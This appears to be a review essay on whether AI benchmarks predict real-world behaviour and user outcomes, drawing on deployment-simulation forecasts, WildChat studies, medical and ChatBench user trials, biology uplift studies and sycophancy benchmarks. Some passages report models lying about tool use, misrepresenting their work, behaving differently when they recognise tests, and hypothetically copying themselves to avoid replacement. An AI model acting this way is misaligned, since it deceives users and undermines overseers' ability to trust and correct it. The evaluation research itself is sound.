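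Real data gave a much weaker relationship. Schultzberg had an LLM judge rate how clearly headlines from the website Upworthy described what readers would get, then compared differences in rating with differences in clicks across 183 experiments. Both measures were fairly reliable (0.93 and 0.74), but even after correction for noise, the ratings explained only 2.3% of the variation in effects. Passing the fitted rule required an improvement of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so nothing passed. Because clarity and clicks are different things, this result is weak evidence about better-matched tests, but it shows that a score can be measured precisely and still predict outcomes poorly.

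In medicine, a measure that predicts the outcome of one treatment may not predict the outcome of another. Statins lower cholesterol and prevent heart attacks. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* points out that a combined hormone therapy also lowered cholesterol but increased cardiac events. Similarly, evidence about a benchmark from prompt changes may not apply to a model change. Pooling the two kinds of change can even create a correlation that neither has alone. Schultzberg constructs two groups of changes in which the squared correlation between score and outcome is zero within each group but 0.81 when they are pooled. This can happen when one group has both higher average scores and better average outcomes.

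Chatbots also change much faster than drug classes, so a relationship found with last year's models may not hold for this year's. Once a company relies on the score alone, it stops collecting the evidence that would show whether the relationship still holds. Schultzberg proposes sending a random share of the approved changes to user trials anyway. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) suggests evaluation in stages modelled on the phases of a drug trial.

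Large companies can most easily gather enough comparisons because they already run many experiments on their products. But the outcomes they usually measure include engagement and revenue. A flattering chatbot might do well on both, so a score that predicted them could lead the college to choose the wrong product.

### When "predictive validity" means stable rankings

Some recent work on AI agents (systems that plan and use tools to complete tasks) uses "predictive validity" differently. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the correlation between a system's rank on a benchmark's tasks and its rank on new tasks. The paper proposes measuring it with held-out scenarios, different types of equipment and reworded requests.

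One piece of evidence comes from a competition in which 149 teams built agents for industrial maintenance. For the planning task, public and hidden rankings had a correlation of 0.69 across 20 entries. For the execution task, the correlation was −0.13 across 13 entries, with an interval of roughly −0.64 to 0.45. The planning scores had only eight distinct values among the 20 teams.

Stable rankings are useful to the college because a flattery ranking that changes with every new set of prompts is unlikely to predict much about students. But stability is not evidence of an effect on users. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data linking their rankings to results in deployed systems, such as how often human operators override an agent.

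## Whether behaviour in a test matches behaviour in use

The first step in the college's chain of inference is that a chatbot which flatters less in a test should also flatter less in ordinary use. Researchers can check this without measuring effects on users, by comparing a forecast made before a model's release with a count of the same behaviour in real conversations afterwards. Companies keep those conversations private, but OpenAI has made the comparison for several of its own models.

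### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI calls its method Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
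4. Have an LLM judge count each known kind of misbehaviour. The resulting rate is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same judge on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

Suppose someone told GPT-5.2 about a lonely week. In the simulation, GPT-5.4 receives the conversation up to that message and writes its own reply, which the user never sees. The judge then checks the reply for emotional reliance, one of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI tracked, which also include hateful content and lying about the use of tools. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They left out enterprise accounts, chats with attachments and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data, so the sample does not cover all ordinary use.

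They compared the method with an existing OpenAI benchmark, Challenging Prompts, which consists of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. A new model that fails fewer of these prompts than its predecessor would be expected to misbehave less after release too. The table gives four examples, with the older model's figure first.

| Misbehaviour and models | Challenging Prompts failed | Simulated rate per 100,000 replies | Real rate per 100,000 replies |
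|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, GPT-5.1 → GPT-5.2 | 15.9% → 2.1% | 37.9 → 27.6 | 38.0 → 17.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5 → GPT-5.1 | 1.8% → 4.1% | 26.1 → 14.3 | 35.2 → 19.7 |
| Extremism, GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4 | 0% → 0% | 0.8 → 1.3 | 0.8 → 4.6 |
| Sexual content, GPT-5.1 → GPT-5.2 | 6.6% → 3.9% | 56.2 → 37.8 | 53.0 → 88.7 |

In 13 cases the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, and the Challenging Prompts benchmark did so in 7. Three of the benchmark's six misses concerned extremism, where no model failed any prompt, so the benchmark could not show a difference. OpenAI had selected the prompts from real conversations for their difficulty, and results on difficult prompts predicted results on typical ones poorly.

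The simulation's results are less impressive for someone deciding whether to release a model, because nobody knows in advance which rates will change a lot. Across all 27 cases, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 20 and the benchmark in 16.

Forecasting the rates themselves is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 would be 15 or about 7. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, partly because some failures are far more common than others in every model. A tougher comparison is with the assumption that the new model will behave like the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat that assumption in 11 of 20 categories but was no more accurate on average. The researchers fixed these forecasts before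 looking at the real rates, although they had improved the method after GPT-5.4's release.

The forecast for emotional reliance was one of those that failed. GPT-5.2's rate was 12.6 per 100,000 replies and the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 10.6, but the actual rate was 32.1, about two and a half times GPT-5.2's. A company worried about users' attachment would have expected little change from the forecast.

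The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on openings from its own real conversations. The rates should have matched, but for some categories they were far apart, so differences between the simulation's set-up and the real product must have affected the results. With a perfect set-up, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI's engineers can probably fix much of this. This is less reassuring for the college, because its product will have its own software, and the same model given the same messages can misbehave at very different rates depending on the software around it.

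In a typical category, rates also varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and the next, perhaps partly because OpenAI kept adjusting the system prompt. A score from launch day can therefore be out of date before a new model arrives.

The simulation covers only one reply, and the earlier replies in the conversation come from the old model. If a new model flattered users from its first message, they might respond differently, which would change the rest of the conversation. Simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments, but those experiments covered the tracked kinds of misbehaviour, and flattery may build up more gradually. The method also can't measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. The same judge labels the simulated and real replies, so the results can match even if the judge consistently makes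 the same mistake.

Replaying real conversations removes many of the cues that reveal a test. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Models increasingly recognise tests, and this may change how they behave. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the safety organisation Apollo Research found explicit reasoning about being evaluated in 41.1% of Astra's test samples, up from 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were weak evidence about the model.

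### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers cannot replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their chats released. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether WildChat could replace the private data. They had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of its conversations, and GPT-5 Thinking judged the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour. They compared the resulting rates with estimates from roughly 200,000 or more private conversations per model.

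For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the forecasts were off by a factor of roughly 3 on average. Across all five models, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.65, and 95% of forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The forecasts can tell common failures from rare ones, which is surprisingly good given that they are based on conversations two or three years old. They are too rough for finer judgements, because if the WildChat forecast is 30 per 100,000 replies, the real rate could easily be 10 or 90.

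The correlation of 0.65 is also of limited use for choosing between models, since it could arise even if WildChat rates reflected only which failures are common in all of them. Sheahan and Carroll therefore compared the models' ranking by WildChat rate with their ranking by real rate, separately for each kind of misbehaviour. The rank correlation averaged 0.57 across 18 categories, which would almost never happen by chance. So WildChat rates do reflect differences between models, but they often put a particular pair in the wrong order. In Williams and colleagues' analysis of the GPT-5 series, they identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

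The forecasts were much worse for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll connect with the work of AI agents, including lying about tools, misrepresenting finished work and concealing uncertainty. Errors there were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. That figure is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 that Sheahan and Carroll report for a group of eight categories containing all six, so it probably comes from a different calculation in which a few huge misses dominate. But a second measure, which allows for chance in counting rare events, was also significantly worse for the agentic categories. The forecasts were probably worse here because WildChat contains little work of this kind. In about two-thirds of the sampled conversations, the user sent at most two messages.

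Concealed uncertainty matters here because it resembles overconfidence, where a chatbot sounds surer than it should. When the judge could not see the model's private reasoning, errors in forecasting concealed uncertainty grew about threefold, more than for any other behaviour tested. Outside researchers usually can't see that reasoning, so their WildChat forecasts of overconfidence are probably less reliable than those of, say, harassment.

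None of the 19 categories is labelled sycophancy or manipulation. All five models come from OpenAI, whose chatbots also produced the WildChat conversations. The college could replay WildChat through Claude and DeepSeek and count how often they flatter the user. The prompts would be more natural than a benchmark's, but the accuracy that Sheahan and Carroll found might not hold for other companies' models or for flattery.

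### Agreement with Anthropic's audit

Sheahan and Carroll also applied WildChat to other companies' models, but they had no access to those companies' conversations, so they could only compare the results with another test. They chose Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to draw out serious misbehaviour such as deception or undermining oversight. For WildChat, 15 models from four companies answered 10,000 prompts. GPT-5.4 Thinking, which had no fixed list of faults to check for, flagged every reply in which it found anything misaligned.

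Eleven models also appeared in Petri results that Anthropic researchers had published, although Sheahan and Carroll had to infer some of the names from release dates. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.973 and put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

Such close agreement is odd because the tests have little in common. Petri builds long, elaborate scenarios, while 3% of the WildChat sample is just a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary conversations may broadly indicate how safe a model is, including when the stakes are high. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday failings, such as making things up or complying too readily, and both tests may be measuring general quality. They don't know which explanation is correct.

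The second explanation seems at least as likely. Model size can make unrelated benchmarks agree in a similar way. Both sets of scores also showed a similar trend over time, so ranking the models by release date might match either ranking fairly well. Researchers could learn more by comparing models of the same age, or by checking separately whether the WildChat scores predict Petri's results for deception and for milder faults.

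An OpenAI judge may also favour OpenAI models. Repeating the WildChat ranking with OpenAI's o3 as judge produced almost the same result (a correlation of 0.971), but o3 could share that preference. Even a perfectly fair judge would have shown only that the two rankings agree (convergent validity), because neither is based on real conversations with the other companies' models.

### Questionnaire answers and agents' actions

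Some tests describe a situation and ask the model what it would do, or which action is right. TrustLLM, for example, casts the model as a babysitter who can either expose the child to something lethal or follow the parents' instructions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that such answers are a poor basis for judging a model's *propensities*, meaning how often it actually shows a behaviour.

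Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young are mainly concerned with agents. An agent consists of a language model and a *scaffold*, the software that supplies it with information, tools and memory and turns its output into actions. Using a questionnaire to predict an agent's behaviour assumes that the model's answers match what it would do inside a scaffold. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give the example of a model that is due for replacement. In the questionnaire, the model is told that it will be retired tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then asked whether it will. An agent might instead see colleagues arranging lunch, a fire-safety policy and a cheerful email about an upgrade. It would have to work out that the email concerned its own replacement, and nobody would suggest making a copy. It could also act over many steps and adjust its plans as it went.

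Models' answers also change when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. If a model gives opposite answers to two descriptions of the same situation, at least one answer is wrong about what it would do. Averaging over many wordings can help when testing ability, but it is less useful for finding out whether an agent will copy itself.

The empirical evidence is suggestive but mostly indirect. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite studies in which models usually refused harmful requests in chat, while agents based on the same models often carried them out. In another study, standard training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. These results are a good reason not to assume that a model that behaves well in chat will also behave well as an agent. But they do not directly test questionnaires, because refusing a request is behaviour rather than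 a description of it. To test questionnaires directly, researchers would have to ask a model what it would do in a situation and then put an agent based on it in that situation.

Some of the other evidence is even weaker. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out that scaffolds help models solve many more problems, but this mainly concerns what a model can do, and a more capable agent is not necessarily more inclined to deceive anyone. They call their case preliminary and consider the question open.

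Personality tests for models also need to be compared with how the models behave in use. In psychology, a questionnaire on extraversion is valid only if people with high scores also behave in a more extraverted way. A model that describes itself as honest or warm might not behave that way in conversation. Likewise, a model's answers about fairness would have to be compared with something like how it ranks real job applications.

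The flattery benchmark avoids part of this problem because it scores the praise a model gives instead of asking the model how it would respond. That praise is close to what a student would receive in a plain chat product. The match would be less certain if the college turned the chatbot into an agent that could read a student's earlier essays, search for sources and send feedback without being asked.

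## Knowledge scores and what users achieve with the model

Even if a chatbot behaves in ordinary use exactly as it did in a test, its score may not predict its effect on users. Some of the clearest evidence comes from knowledge tests, such as medical exams and maths questions. These are not behavioural benchmarks, because they score whether a model's answers are right rather than how it treats people. But they suit the item-by-item comparison described earlier, because the same answer key can be used to score the model, people alone and people using the model.

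Knowledge also seems like it should pass easily from model to user, because a user who asks a question the model can answer should end up with the answer.

### A trial of medical advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,298 adults in the UK in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. (Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks.) Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about illnesses that people might notice at home, from a common cold to a bleed around the brain. They revised each scenario until they agreed what the patient should do, using a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The scenarios included irrelevant details about the patient's lifestyle and medical history, so participants had to work out what mattered.

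The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Participants imagined that the symptoms were their own and said which health service they needed and which conditions they had considered in deciding. Their answer about conditions counted as correct if it included at least one on the doctors' list. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

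When given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right service 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right service in fewer than 44.2%. The control group, which had no chatbot, did about as well at choosing a service and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. That means it named one in no more than about 48% of cases, so it also failed more than half the time. All four groups tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

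The fall from 94.9% to under 34.5% is the trial's most striking result, but the choice of service probably matters more to a patient, and the models' own advantage over the control group was smaller on that question. The scoring may also exaggerate the fall. An answer counted as correct if it included one matching condition, so a model that listed many conditions had more chances to be right than a person who named one or two. Even so, anyone who had seen only the models' own answers would have expected the chatbot groups to beat the control group on both questions, and they beat it on neither.

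### Where the information was lost

Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which makes it possible to see how far the right answer got.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition came up in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Average number of relevant conditions in the user's answer (95% interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 |

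The control group averaged 0.55 to 0.67 relevant conditions per answer.

Some users never gave the model all the information it needed. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message was incomplete. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. A doctor would normally draw out the missing details, since patients often don't know which symptoms are important.

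The models made mistakes too. Two people sent very similar descriptions of the bleed around the brain. The model told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

More information was lost between the models' replies and the users' final answers. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, but at most half that share of final answers contained one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users named an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, hardly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

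Even a test that scored what the models said in real conversations might have misled a buyer. Of the three models, Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often, yet its users named the fewest relevant conditions. The differences between models are small enough that this could be chance, but they are no evidence that better suggestions led to better answers.

### Exam questions about the same conditions

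Developers usually demonstrate a model's medical knowledge with exam questions, so Bean and colleagues checked whether scores on such questions would have predicted the trial's results. They selected 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams, that mentioned the conditions in the trial's scenarios. They then made 30 comparisons, one for each model on each scenario.

The models' exam scores were largely uncorrelated with their users' results. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. The exam scores were higher than the users' scores at naming conditions in all 30 comparisons, and at choosing a service in 26. That difference alone means little, because answering a multiple-choice question is a different task from diagnosing yourself, and scores on a harder task can still rank topics or models in the same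 order.

Part of the reason may be noise. Only six of the exam questions concerned tinnitus and ten the bleed around the brain, and with six questions a single answer moves the score by 17 percentage points. As with the noisy flattery scores discussed earlier, this would hide some of any real relationship. The comparison is also mostly between topics, with only three models, so it can't settle whether exam scores would correctly rank fifty models by how much they help patients. It does give a hospital good reason not to treat a pass on the heart-and-lung questions as evidence that patients with chest pain will get the right idea from the chatbot. (Simulated patients were a poor guide to the human results too.)

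An exam question doesn't test either of the steps where information was lost in the trial. It supplies the relevant facts in clinical language, and marking stops when the model answers.

### ChatBench

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) allows a closer comparison because people and models answered the same questions. It used 396 multiple-choice questions from the knowledge benchmark MMLU, covering school and college maths, physics and moral judgements. In the main study, 650 people each answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Half were assigned to try each of the nine by themselves first, and the others could go straight to the chatbot. Everyone had to send the chatbot at least one real message per question but could otherwise use it as they liked, and they earned a ten-cent bonus for each correct answer.

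The researchers tested the models alone in two ways. In the letter-only test, which resembles the method behind several public leaderboards, the model had to reply with just A, B, C or D. In the free-text test, the model received the same question and options but could reply in any form, and GPT-4o then extracted its answer.

Letter-only scores differed from the accuracy of people using the model by an average of 21 percentage points across the five sets of questions and two models. Free-text scores differed by 10. Letting the model reply as it would in a chat therefore halved the error, without changing the questions or recruiting anyone. This is probably because a chatbot normally works through a maths problem in writing, which the letter-only test prevents. On one leaderboard that used a letter-only format, GPT-4o got only 48% of the high-school maths questions right.

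The free-text test still exaggerated the difference between the models. GPT-4o led Llama by 25 points when the models worked alone, but by only 9 points among people who went straight to the chatbot and 5 among those who tried the question themselves first. A buyer who saw the 25-point gap might pay for the larger model even though a small one that runs on a phone would serve users nearly as well. Both kinds of test ranked the better model first, but with two models there was an even chance of that happening by luck.

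Predictions for individual questions were weaker. The correlation between the model's free-text accuracy on a question and its users' accuracy was 0.45 or 0.46, depending on whether people tried the question first, so the model's score accounted for about a fifth of the variation in users' accuracy. Sampling error alone can't explain a correlation this low. Chang and colleagues calculated that it would have lowered the correlation only to between 0.88 and 0.94 if users' answers had come from the same distribution as the model's.

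Users bring knowledge of their own, so it may be unfair to expect the model's score to predict their accuracy. Chang and colleagues therefore also tried to predict the improvement, meaning users' accuracy with the chatbot minus people's accuracy without it, but the correlation fell to about 0.27. Combining the model's score with people's unaided accuracy worked better, giving correlations of 0.55 and 0.63 with users' accuracy. A benchmark maker could therefore improve the forecast by measuring how hard people find each question, which takes much less work than watching them use every new model.

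### Why users and models got different answers

A benchmark like MMLU would accurately represent a conversation if the user pasted in the question and submitted the model's answer. GPT-4o classified all the ChatBench conversations and labelled only 34% as following this pattern.

In over 300 cases, a user working with GPT-4o got a question wrong that the model had answered correctly in all 50 attempts by itself. Most of these errors did not come from users ignoring good advice, because GPT-4o had given the correct answer in only 36% of the conversations. It gave no clear answer in 43% and a wrong one in 21%. Most of these users had not copied out the question. Often they asked a related one and left out something essential, such as a number needed for the calculation.

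In the medical trial, by contrast, users did not use many of the model's correct suggestions. The format of the questions probably explains the difference. A ChatBench user who saw the right answer could match it to one of four options, while a patient who saw two or three possible illnesses had nothing to check them against. A knowledge score could therefore predict users' results better for multiple-choice homework than for open-ended advice.

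Users also correctly answered some questions that the model alone got right less than 10% of the time. In nearly half of those conversations, the model had supplied the correct answer, so something in the user's prompts had helped it. In other cases users spotted the model's mistake themselves, especially with Llama, which made more mistakes. Among participants who tried each question first, the chatbot helped correct 54% of wrong answers and led participants to change 10% of right answers to wrong ones.

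ChatBench users therefore gained from the chatbot, while the medical trial's users didn't. The two studies differed in format, and they also compared the chatbot with different alternatives. People who worked alone in ChatBench were supposed to have no outside help, whereas the medical control group could use the web. A chatbot with a given knowledge score can be much better than no help and still be no better than a search engine.

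### How much depends on the user

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reanalysed the ChatBench data with a statistical model that separates each question's difficulty from each person's ability. They estimated that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16, with overlapping uncertainty intervals.

The result for Llama is surprising. In the study, Llama alone answered 39% of the questions correctly, while people without help answered 55.5% correctly. A school that compared those two numbers would conclude that Llama could only lower its students' scores.

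Riedl and Weidmann argue that people and models achieve something together that neither could alone. They report that people improved even on questions the model could not solve, and that people using GPT-4o beat GPT-4o by itself. The second claim seems to conflict with Chang and colleagues, who found that people using GPT-4o did worse on maths than the model's own free-text score. The disagreement probably comes from how the model was tested alone. Riedl and Weidmann put the gap between the two models alone at 32 points, while the free-text scores put it at 25, so they seem to have used a different measure. If that measure restricted the model to a single letter, the model may easily solve some of the questions it "could not solve" when it can write out its reasoning. Users' gains are real either way, but it is less certain how much people contributed to them.

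Their analysis also separates how well people solve problems alone from how well they solve them with a chatbot. The two abilities have a correlation of up to 0.64, but at least 38% of the variation in the second can't be predicted from the first. People whose messages showed more awareness of what the chatbot did and didn't know got better results with it, though they were no better at answering the questions alone. The least able people gained the most, and the chatbot narrowed the skill gap by roughly 59%. A benchmark's validity may therefore depend on who uses the model. A score that predicts results among people who write careful prompts could fail to predict them among first-year college students.

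The interface also matters. Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people saw an AI's recommendation and an explanation but couldn't reply. People with the AI did worse than people without it on every item the AI got wrong, and almost all the gains came from following it when it was right. An accuracy score should be a better guide to how people do with this kind of product, because they can't correct the AI's mistakes by asking further questions or cause new ones by asking bad questions.

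### Newer models and better results

The medical trial ran from August to October 2024, and ChatBench used models of the same generation. Current models have far more knowledge, but a lack of model knowledge did not limit people's results in the trial, since the models already scored 94.9% when given the full scenario. Higher exam scores are therefore a poor reason to expect better results for patients. A model that asked better questions or made its best suggestion stand out would be a good reason to expect them. Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether newer models would help real users or only widen the gap between the model's knowledge and what people get from it.

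A Google study of people with real symptoms provides evidence that better questions help. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app to one of five versions of a chatbot. One version, based on Gemini 2.0 Flash, was instructed only to stick to health topics, so the user led the conversation. The other four were instructed to draw out more information before reaching a final diagnosis. The researchers then checked whether the chatbot's top five diagnoses included the one each participant reported getting from a clinician.

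All four interviewing versions were significantly more accurate than the user-led one. Those that used doctors' standard questions were right 77.5% of the time, and those that chose their own questions 72.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The versions differed in their instructions, so testing the underlying model on an exam would not have revealed the improvement. But Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list of five diagnoses, not what participants concluded from it. Their result is relevant to the problem of users leaving out information the model needs, but it doesn't show whether they would pick the right diagnosis from the list.

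Realistic wording can also raise a model's score. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on how urgently a patient needed care. The models were right 63.6% of the time in a constrained exam format and 70.1% of the time with messages written as a patient might write them. Developers therefore can't correct an exam score for realism simply by lowering it. No patients took part, so the higher score is not necessarily closer to what users would achieve.

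Some trials with people have found large benefits. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model were right and none of the others were. The students had several years of training, so they could probably describe a case properly and judge the suggestions better than the general public. Help could also make more difference with the rare disease than with the common conditions in the British trial, where participants may have recognised the symptoms themselves.

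Even with a good result of this kind, the college choosing a feedback chatbot would still need to know whether students learn anything, because these studies measured people while they had the model's help. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes one study in which a little practice with an AI tutor may have helped struggling middle-schoolers with maths, and another in which an AI assistant lowered college students' engagement and grades.

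### Tests of dangerous knowledge

AI companies also test whether their models know things that could help someone make a biological weapon. They treat a high score as a warning that a novice could do something dangerous with the model that they couldn't do with the internet alone. On one such test, a leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists.

Most trials that check the forecast with people have been small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, lists earlier trials with 8, 10 and 30 participants. Two larger studies appeared in February 2026, with sharply different results.

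Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices written and coding problems in biology, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without models on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. But the models alone often did better than the novices using them, as in the medical trial. The study was not fully randomised, because ten participants alternated between working with and without models.

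In the other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models. The researchers had chosen the models partly for their high scores on biology benchmarks. Of the novices with the models, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, though those with the models tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

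The two results are compatible. Zhang and colleagues took their problems from benchmarks, so the model's test closely resembled the user's task. Laboratory work differs much more from the benchmark problems, and the scores did not predict how well users did it.

The laboratory result leaves open whether the models made a difference. Only nine people finished, and the 95% interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that in this field missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. They want researchers who find no significant effect to also test whether the effect falls within a range agreed in advance to be safe.

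The small effect may partly be due to the models' mistakes. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the models had often given wrong advice, and did much worse when prompts were poor. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. Better models might still change little if laboratory work depends on practical skill that a chatbot can't teach. The biology benchmarks overstated how useful the 2025 models would be to novices, but a company can't assume that a newer model with high scores is equally harmless.

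## Sycophancy scores and users' trust, beliefs and choices

Makers of sycophancy tests define sycophancy in different ways, whereas makers of knowledge tests agree on what a right answer is. Scores from different sycophancy tests can lead a buyer to opposite conclusions about the same model. Anyone comparing a sycophancy score with effects on users therefore needs to know which behaviour the test measured.

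### Two tests with opposite rankings

Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested on one sycophancy benchmark, SycEval, and the least sycophantic on another, ELEPHANT.

SycEval uses maths problems and medical questions with known answers to measure whether a model abandons its answer when the user objects. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes the procedure. An LLM judge marks the model's answer as correct or incorrect, and another language model writes the objection. The objection uses invented evidence to argue for a plausible wrong answer if the model was right, or for the right answer if it was wrong. A switch from right to wrong counts as "regressive" sycophancy, and a switch from wrong to right counts as "progressive" sycophancy.

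The headline sycophancy rate in the original SycEval study counts both switches from right to wrong answers and switches from wrong to right. Batista and Griffiths (2026) note in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that the study found sycophancy in 58.2% of cases, but that models switched from right to wrong in only 14.7%. About three-quarters of the headline rate therefore came from models correcting a mistake, which Ye and colleagues treat as the opposite of sycophancy.

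ELEPHANT tests how models respond to requests for personal advice, which usually have no answer key. Its prompts include open-ended requests for advice and posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and other users vote on who was in the wrong. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) lists the three behaviours ELEPHANT scores: validating the user's emotions and perspective, being indirect instead of giving clear guidance, and accepting the user's framing without question. ELEPHANT also includes pairs of posts that describe one conflict from opposite sides, to test whether the model tells both people they did nothing wrong.

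A model can easily do well on one of these tests and badly on the other. Training it to defend a correct sum against a pushy user does not necessarily teach it to tell someone that they treated a friend badly. Ye and colleagues give this explanation for the opposite rankings, and it is probably right. However, they compare rankings by model family, and different versions of Gemini may behave differently. Gemini ranked well on ELEPHANT, but in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), which uses conflicts at work and in private life, the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the three most sycophantic models and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least sycophantic.

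Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers to find out what researchers mean by "sycophancy". They sorted the behaviours by whether the model defers to the user's position or flatters the user as a person, and whether it does so openly or subtly. Open agreement with a factual error appeared in 44 papers. Only 16 covered subtle support for a user's opinion, such as leaving out the other side, and only one covered subtle deference to the user's abilities.

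They also asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Almost all of the researchers (94.3%) considered sycophancy a significant problem in current AI, but they disagreed about what it is. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.184. The average of all 106 was very reliable, at 0.960, but this follows from averaging so many people:

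reliability of the average = 106 × 0.184 / (1 + 105 × 0.184) = 0.960

A benchmark usually reflects the views of a few people, so another team's benchmark could easily count different behaviours as sycophantic. Experts agreed most about a model giving up a correct answer under pressure. They rated unwarranted praise as clearly sycophantic (1.74), but a deferential tone as close to neutral (0.21).

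### How the wording of a test affects the score

Even a clearly defined test can measure something unintended. SycEval reported that models caved more often on maths problems when the user objected before the model answered (61.75%) than when the user objected afterwards (56.52%). *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two kinds of objection also differed in wording. A user who objects before the model answers has to name an answer, whereas in the milder of the later objections the user only said that the model was wrong.

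Gupta and colleagues added the missing version, in which the user objects after the model has answered and names an answer. Naming an answer made models follow the user 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points more often. When early and late objections both named one, the effect of timing reversed in three of five tests, and models followed the user less often when the objection came first. These were small open-weight models, whereas SycEval scored commercial ones, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But SycEval's early and late objections differ in wording in the same way for every model.

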